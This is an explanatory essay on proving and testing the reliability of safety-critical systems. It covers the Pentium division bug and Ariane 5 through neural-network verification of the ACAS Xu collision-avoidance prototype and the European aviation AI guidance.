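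Software engineers also have no equivalent of loading a wing to 1.5 times its limit load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than because some identifiable stress is too high. With no such stress to increase, testers cannot establish a safety margin.

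Parnas saw mathematical logic as one possible substitute for continuity. It can deal with functions that jump, so engineers might use it to prove a program correct. In 1985 he thought the field was far from doing this for even small software systems. Computer arithmetic turned out to be a good place to try it after the expensive Pentium division error.

### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as a chip that produces one binary digit of the answer at a time. Its method, SRT division, is long division in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits let the chip choose a digit that is slightly too high and correct for it at the next step, much as 29 can be written as three tens minus one.

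Call the divisor d, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and call the amount still to be divided p. At each step the chip chooses a digit q and calculates the next remainder:

p_next = 4(p − qd).

The Pentium's division method works only if the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 of the divisor d. The chip looks up each quotient digit q in a table with 2,048 cells, using the first seven bits of the remainder and the first four bits of the divisor after its leading 1. Five cells near the top edge of the table contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

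In those cells p is just under 8/3 of d. The correct digit, 2, keeps the next remainder within the limit, but 0 makes it about 10 times d, which is too large for later digits to correct. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) calls it a popular misconception that the method can recover from such a mistake.

Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, puts the error rate at only about one in 9 billion random divisions. Edelman's analysis explains why the rate is so low. The chip can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor begins with one of five four-bit patterns followed by six ones. Only 5 divisors in 1,024 meet this condition, and most divisions by those still give the right answer.

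Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found one of the Pentium's division errors in October 1994. Three Pentiums gave him the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Scaled and written in binary, that divisor starts with 1.0 followed by 23 ones.

### Why the tests missed it

The Pentium calculates internally with 64 significant bits, the first of which is always 1. That leaves 2^126 pairs of numbers to divide, or about 10^38. A machine checking a billion pairs a second would need about 3 × 10^21 years. Random testing does much better, since about 27 billion divisions would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the fault. Intel's own testers found it in May 1994, a year after the chip went on sale.

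A tester who knew about the table could have tested its cells directly. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, whom Edelman quotes, explained that this could fail too, because testers will not write a test for a cell they believe the chip can never reach.

Shirriff found physical evidence that fits this explanation. Intel had said that a faulty script left five entries out of the table. Shirriff read the table off the chip with a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. All 16 lay between the correct upper boundary of the table and a line drawn one eighth too low. He therefore thinks that Intel's engineers made a mathematical mistake about where the remainder could go. Intel fixed the table by filling every unused cell with 2, so the engineers no longer needed to know exactly where the boundary was. This also simplified the table enough to shrink its circuit by about a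 third.

Intel and IBM then disagreed about the operational profile, and therefore about how much the fault mattered. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, which implies roughly 900 random divisions a day. IBM, which made a competing processor, estimated that customers could encounter one every few days. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and thinks IBM chose numbers likely to trigger the fault. He knows of nobody except Nicely who noticed it in actual use. Still, anyone could type in a bad pair of numbers and see the wrong answer every time. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

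### Proving every division correct

The mathematics that explains the fault can also be used to rule it out for all 10^38 pairs, and Edelman gives the proof. For each digit q from −2 to 2, consider the remainders between (q − 2/3)d and (q + 2/3)d, where d is the divisor. These five ranges overlap and together cover everything from −8/3 of d to 8/3 of d. If the chip always picks a digit whose range contains the current remainder p, then p − qd is at most 2/3 of d in size. Multiplying by 4 gives at most 8/3 of d, so the next remainder is also within the limit, and by induction so is every later one.

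After k steps, the answer is

p₀/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + q_(k−1)/4^(k−1) + (p_k/d)/4^k.

The final term is the part of the answer not yet computed. It is at most (8/3)/4^k, so after 30 steps it is below 10^−17.

This leaves only the table to check. Each cell covers a small range of remainders and divisors, and its digit has to work for all of them. The conditions are linear in p and d, so the worst cases lie at the corners of the part of the cell that the chip can reach, just as the bolt's worst cases lay at the extremes of preload and pull. Randal Bryant, another computer scientist, wrote a program that checks such a table automatically. Edelman warns that a checker may reject a good table if it doesn't account for which cells are out of reach. Edelman also doubted that Bryant's program could work directly on the Pentium chip.

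Processor makers soon adopted machine-checked proofs, in which a program verifies every logical step. AMD used one for the division routine of its K5 chip, and Intel formally verified the floating-point arithmetic of later processors. Such proofs give a worst-case guarantee over every operand, which no feasible number of tests could do.

Arithmetic suits proof for two reasons. Its specification is exact, because an international standard requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last bit. The algorithm also repeats one simple step, so an engineer who proves that the step preserves the limit on the remainder has covered the whole calculation. Most software lacks both advantages. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said they could not yet do so for any problem. Arithmetic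 hardware has since become a good candidate for such assurance.

Littlewood and Strigini also noted that a proof applies to a description of the product, and the physical chip can differ from that description. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency because the circuit had too little electrical margin. A proof about the logic would not have caught this error, so conventional physical tests are needed to justify treating the circuit as logic.

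### Ariane 5 and the number that did not fit

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the loss to the conversion of a single number (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, computers that calculate its orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine aligned the instruments before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the computer entered flight mode. This let controllers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but its developers kept the routine because it had worked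 well.

The routine calculated horizontal bias, which *The Ariane 5 Failure* explains is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. According to BTW Media, the program converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which had the same upper limit as the counter described earlier. When the value passed 32,767, the conversion failed and the computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. But the backup ran the same software, and both units failed within about one data cycle of each other.

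Engineers had looked for this kind of error. Lions reports that they identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. A bolt's rating rests on similar reasoning, but the bolt's designer calculates the loads. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference system.

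The supplier rigorously tested the hardware in environmental conditions harsher than expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. The board concluded that such a ground test would have exposed the fault. Engineers elsewhere ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but they replaced the reference systems with software models that did not contain the faulty conversion.

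A single test on the right trajectory would have exposed the Ariane 5 fault, so it was not rare in the way the Pentium's was. A proof could also have helped, but only with the right assumptions. An engineer who assumed Ariane 4's range of speeds could have correctly proved that the number would fit, but that proof would not have prevented the crash.

The board also criticised the reference system's specification for lacking a proper rating, because it did not state the operating limits that followed from how the system was built. The board wanted a statement of such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, since it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for the same of software generally, on the grounds that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

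### A hundred thousand years of testing

Even under the correct operating conditions, testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that aviation requires. The usual target is a catastrophic failure rate below 10^−9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is less strict than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

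Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of its running for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. The zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence would require three times as long.

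*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Faster testing helps only some systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of 16 days. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second in normal use, so its testers cannot save time this way.

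Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but by then bugs would be so rare that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

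Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Measuring how often the versions fail together would again take an impractical amount of testing for a target of 10^−9.

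### Trust in the design

Aviation authorities do certify software for critical systems, so they must rely on something besides testing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the usual process. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it. They look for hazards, write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the requirements are adequate. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble the evidence and arguments into an *assurance case*, which supports the decision to put the system into service.

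The verification is mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. It has still worked remarkably well, although Butler and Finelli predicted in 1993 that disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in methods. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. Investigators have traced all the failures to the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Ariane 5 fits this pattern, since its reference systems shut down exactly as specified.

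Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) explains how confidence in a system's design can reduce the testing it needs. Suppose engineers examine a system and are 95 per cent sure it has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failing. A new type of aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year. Experience from each year then supports confidence in the next, a method called *bootstrapping*.

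Most of this assurance comes from the engineers' initial 95 per cent confidence that the system has no faults. A system without faults never fails, so they already believed it had at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving any period. If a faulty system would fail at the rate that makes the prediction least reliable, n hours without failure raise the chance of surviving another 10n hours only to about 96 per cent.

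The safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable.

Littlewood and Strigini question whether a good development process can justify so much prior confidence. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 per cent would take 18 successes in a row. Each of those 18 products would need an enormous amount of failure-free use before it could be counted as a success. The new project would also have to resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance.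 For instance, experience with automatic landing systems may not help much in predicting the reliability of fly-by-wire controls.

The good record of modern aircraft is evidence that the process works, but that evidence came only after the aircraft entered service. Littlewood and Strigini quote an avionics standard that omitted numerical requirements for software errors because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious and did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more reliability must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

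Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet examine a neural network thoroughly enough to have this kind of confidence in its design. Where possible, they would surround the network with simpler, conventionally engineered components that check what it does.

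## ACAS Xu: checking neural networks over a whole flight envelope

An experimental version of ACAS Xu is a good test of Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts. ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The experimental version uses small neural networks, with only five inputs each, and its designers trained them on an exact specification. Researchers have spent nearly a decade trying to prove things about these networks.

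### A table squeezed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. It gives many needless alerts in dense traffic, and even a small change to its rules requires extensive analysis. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table. The designers modelled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision to find the expected penalty for every manoeuvre in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty.

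Regulators judge these systems mainly by averages, so the resulting guarantee is probabilistic. A *near mid-air collision* means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The *risk ratio* is the probability of this happening with the system in use, divided by the probability without it. Developers estimate it by simulating encounters from a statistical model of real traffic, and they supplement this with flight tests. For the airliner version of ACAS X, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then ran a nine-month trial in ordinary operations.

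ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal table covers five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the two are no longer safely separated in altitude.

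*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. These networks are a research prototype, and the version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted still uses tables.

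Developers had tested the earlier system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues objected that such testing cannot rule out errors on untested inputs, so they sought worst-case guarantees.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, in six layers of 50. A ReLU adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on the sum if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

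ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

The ReLU function consists of two straight lines, so once an analyst fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to linear equations. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly decide whether any input in a given region violates a property.

A toy network has one input x and two ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x, and it outputs the sum of the two ReLUs. Checking four cases is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1. If only the first ReLU is on, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If neither is on, the output is 0. The fourth case, with both on, can never happen.

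With 300 ReLUs, each on or off, there are 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex, the tool that Katz, Barrett and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It treats the values entering and leaving a ReLU as separate variables and lets them mismatch temporarily while it searches for an input that violates the property. It repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of every variable. If the value entering a ReLU cannot be negative anywhere in the region, that ReLU is on and needs no split. Often, Reluplex split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the narrowed ranges determined whether the rest were on or off.

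The researchers first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours. None of the other solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in less than ten seconds each. They then tried ten properties closer to what a certification authority might ask:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
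| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and getting closer, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all |
| The advisory is the expected one in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | proved for all |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | out of time |
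| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which the researchers considered acceptable, so the property was at fault. In the last row's counterexample, the network really did disagree with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

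These are worst-case guarantees for continuous regions, but some of the regions are tiny. One of the properties about an intruder straight ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of the nose, almost exactly opposite headings, and speeds near the top of the range. That is about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The only property that covered a network's entire input space was the one about strong turns, and Reluplex timed out on it.

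Rounding errors could also make Reluplex's answers wrong. It uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and recalculates when the error gets too large. The researchers acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

### Why large networks are hard to check

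Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed example of "yes". Deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given range is in NP because a computer can quickly run the network on a proposed input and check the output. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

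The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, every variable is true or false, and the task is to satisfy a list of n clauses such as "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "not C" with 1 − C. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The value of y is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up y over all the clauses, and this sum can reach n only if some input satisfies every clause. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

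A network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which the construction has to exclude. The paper's expression for excluding them allows 0.5, but this is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so it is enough to add this as an output and require it to be zero.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to check. In the experiments, the deepest nesting of splits was 69, well short of the 300 possible. But the worst-case work still grows exponentially, now with the number of ReLUs instead of the number of inputs. ACAS Xu has few inputs, so checking a grid might take less computation.

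### Tracing collisions backwards

None of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft collide. A network can output a turn command whenever a property requires one and still output it too late, or reverse it five seconds later. To check for collisions, an analyst has to study the networks in closed loop, as engineers do with flight control laws.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked ACAS Xu's neural networks for collisions under assumptions that favor the system. In their model, both aircraft fly at constant speed. The intruder flies straight, and the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu has perfect sensors and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The model checks once a second for a collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. A proof under these assumptions would not show that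 real flights are safe, because real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy. But if the aircraft collide even in this model, sensor error or a slow pilot cannot be the cause.

Bak and Tran changed the system slightly to make it easier to check. Their version rounds the positions, speeds and heading to the nearest cell of a grid before each decision, a step called *state quantisation*. Every situation within a cell then gets the same advisory, which the analyst can find by running the network once. The analyst never has to examine the network's internals, so its size and type don't matter.

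They also begin with the collisions. Only the relative position of the two aircraft matters, so they put the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east. In every collision, the other aircraft is then somewhere in a circle with a radius of 500 feet. They divide the possible collisions as follows:

- 4 squares, each 500 feet wide, to cover the circle
- 11 bands of the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
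- 12 bands of intruder speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second
- 240 bands of heading, each 1.5 degrees wide
- 5 previous advisories
- 2 vertical cases, depending on whether the aircraft stay level with each other or are still closing vertically

This gives

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

partitions. The system works out to a range of 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. Covering every position within that range would take about 46,000 squares instead of four.

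For each partition, the computer calculates exactly which positions one second earlier could have led there, given the turn in progress. It keeps only the cells in which the network would have commanded that turn, then repeats the process for the second before. This method is called *backward reachability*. If no cells remain, no flight can end in that collision. If the steps lead back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a complete path from outside the system's range to a collision.

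The first such paths usually appeared in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving clear of its path, and the network turns the slower aircraft back into that path. The system causes this collision, but it could still have an excellent risk ratio if it prevents many more collisions than it causes.

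A third case lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network receives two very different numbers for nearly the same situation. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The jump resembles the overflow of a 16-bit counter, but it occurs in the network's input.

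### A narrower rating

Many of the counterexamples involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove a weaker claim about fast aircraft only. They used a finer grid, with squares of 250 feet and speed bands of 50 feet per second. For own speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, this gives

16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 3,686,400

partitions. In about 32 minutes, a large server showed that none of them contains a reachable collision. The proof covers every intruder speed, direction and heading in the operating range.

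This is in effect a rating, limited to own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The lower limit is close to a real boundary, because the original networks fail at 964.1 feet per second. But the permitted speeds, about 590 to 710 knots, are faster than airliners cruise, let alone most unmanned aircraft.

The rating also applies only to the rounded system. If a proof fails, Bak and Tran can keep halving the cells until they either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original one. But a successful proof does not rule out collisions caused by the original networks. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by building the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, although it would usually make performance slightly worse.

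### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation found collisions. They drew starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range and ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, with 100 batches for each vertical case. When the aircraft stayed level with each other, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When they were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

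At that rate, about 93 per cent of batches would contain no collision. A tester with one of these batches could use the 3/n rule to claim that fewer than two in a million such encounters end in a collision. The claim would be true, although the system has counterexamples that a computer can find in a minute.

The simulations also underestimated how fast an aircraft can be flying and still collide. Among encounters with vertical closure, the fastest aircraft to collide in simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, but tracing backwards found a collision at 964. An engineer who set a minimum speed of 400 feet per second based on the 150 million simulations would have set it much too low.

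None of these figures predicts how often real aircraft would collide, because real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and directions. An earlier evaluation of the networks drew 1.5 million encounters from a model of real manoeuvres, included sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. But as Bak and Tran point out, that evaluation could not separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the networks.

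### Bounding the probability of failure

If a network fails on some inputs, engineers need to know how likely those inputs are. Sampling can estimate this probability, but an unlucky sample can make the estimate wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed limits on the probability in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which engineers often use to describe sensor noise.

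Their program divides the input space into boxes, which they call *probabilistic hulls*. For each box, it tries to prove that the property holds everywhere inside or fails everywhere inside, by calculating limits on the network's outputs. It then adds up the probabilities of the boxes:

P(safe boxes) ≤ P(property holds) ≤ 1 − P(unsafe boxes).

The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the undecided boxes. The program keeps dividing the most probable undecided box. To choose where to cut, it samples points in the box and favours those whose outputs are close to violating the property, so the cuts follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. This leaves large boxes where the inputs are all safe or all unsafe.

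Li and colleagues tried this on nine of the ACAS Xu networks. For the network with the tightest bounds, the probability that the property holds is between 98.5 and 100 per cent. For another, it is between 92.3 and 97.2 per cent, which means the network fails on at least 2.8 per cent of the assumed inputs. With parallel computing, each calculation took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. A simpler method that always cuts a box across its longest side did not finish any of them within two hours.

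These percentages are harder to interpret as measures of safety. Li and colleagues describe the property as forbidding the network to choose "clear of conflict", but the property with the same number in the Reluplex experiments forbids that advisory from having the *worst* score, which is a different requirement. The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about the aircraft.

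The method is also far too coarse for aviation's usual targets. The gap between its limits ranges from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points across the nine networks. Three thousand random trials without a failure would give a tighter limit of 0.1 per cent, though only at 95 per cent confidence. More inputs make the problem harder, and for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs the gap was between 8 and 65 percentage points. The limits also hold only for the assumed bell curve, which may not match the operational profile.

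### Storing the errors

Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes. The original table gives the required advisory at every point of its grid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run the network at each of these points and list the ones where its output differs from the table, along with the correct advisories. In flight, the system uses the stored advisory if the current point is on the list, and otherwise uses the network. This combination, called a *Safety Net*, is right at every grid point however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

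Engineers train and test an ACAS Xu network on the same complete set of points, because the network only has to memorise a finite table. In most machine learning, they test a network on examples it did not see in training, to measure how well it generalises.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, openly available relatives of the ACAS X systems. The horizontal one consists of 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each. The vertical one, which advises climbs and descents, has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each. Sizes are in MiB, a unit about 5 per cent larger than a megabyte:

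| System | Points the networks get right | Networks | List of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By these percentages, the list needs about 7,500 corrections for the horizontal system and more than 800,000 for the vertical one. The researchers suspect that the horizontal networks have trouble with the same jump from −180 to 180 degrees that appeared in Bak and Tran's counterexample. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

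Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but this overstates the networks' savings because the simplified systems have much smaller tables. A Safety Net returns only one advisory for each grid point, so a plain array with one byte per point would return the same advisories. The array would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They stress that the full systems have far larger grids, so their figures do not predict the size of a real product. It is not yet known whether the networks would save any memory in the full systems.

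### Between the grid points

An aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the Safety Net rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest point before choosing an advisory. In the horizontal system, each angle has 41 values. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 50,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of almost 4,000 feet. The original table-based systems instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points, so they may give a different advisory for the same situation.

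Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the idea, from 2021, in which Damour and colleagues divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, with the table's grid values as their edges. For each box, a verification tool tried to prove that every advisory the network could give within it was consistent with the table. Where the proof failed, the system stored the table's entries for that box. The guarantee covered the continuous regions between points, so the system did not need to round its inputs.

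That stronger guarantee covered fewer operating conditions. Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft with no vertical separation left, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. The newer horizontal system also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second, but includes eight values for the time until the aircraft are closest. Running the network once is enough to check a point, but not a box, which requires a proof about every point inside it. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee from points to regions for future work.

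Both versions also define a correct advisory as the one in the table. The designers optimised the table to minimise expected cost, which does not guarantee that it prevents every collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues show that such a table can give no advisory just before a collision, because by then neither climbing nor descending would help. A Safety Net reproduces this behaviour and any mistakes in the table, much as Ariane 5's computers followed their specification when they shut down. Someone would still have to do an analysis like Bak and Tran's on the finished system to find out whether the aircraft avoid each other.

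### The European rules so far

Christensen and colleagues designed their Safety Nets with certification in mind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The guidance extends the usual assurance process with steps for managing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. EASA also asks for evidence that the model behaves stably throughout its operational design domain.

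One objective in the guidance is a numerical limit on how much worse the model performs on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that the limits available from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets the objective because this difference is exactly zero. That is true at the grid points, where the training and test inputs are the same, but it does not show how good the advisories are between the points, where the aircraft will be. A certification authority would still have to decide whether the rounding is acceptable.

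The guidance is still changing. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for a ten-week consultation. It extends the guidance to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to more advanced automation. It also splits the objective about new inputs into one part that applies before training and one that applies after. Christensen and colleagues think their method satisfies the second part, but concede that the theoretical limits remain too loose for the first. EASA (2026) still called the third issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators.

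Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace, it is meant to help the industry meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not finished responding to them.

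Meanwhile, industry is writing its own standard, AS6983, through a joint working group of SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. They report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, the middle of five levels, for applications such as recognising runway signs. A system whose failure could be catastrophic requires level A.

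## Image classifiers: proofs for small regions around known inputs

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and a table gives the right advisory at every grid point. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and no such table, because nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show a cat. Its developers have only a collection of photographs that people have labelled, so researchers have mostly limited their proofs to pictures almost identical to one of those.

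### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels of photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet accurate neural networks mislabeled the changed pictures. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the property these networks lacked *robustness*, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

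Small changes to many pixels can add up. A classifier might multiply each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight and sum the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one pixel value by 0.03 typically moves the total by 0.0003. Changing all of them by 0.03, each in the direction that does the most harm, moves it by about 0.9.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual specification. Choose an image x\* and a distance ε. Every image x with

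‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε

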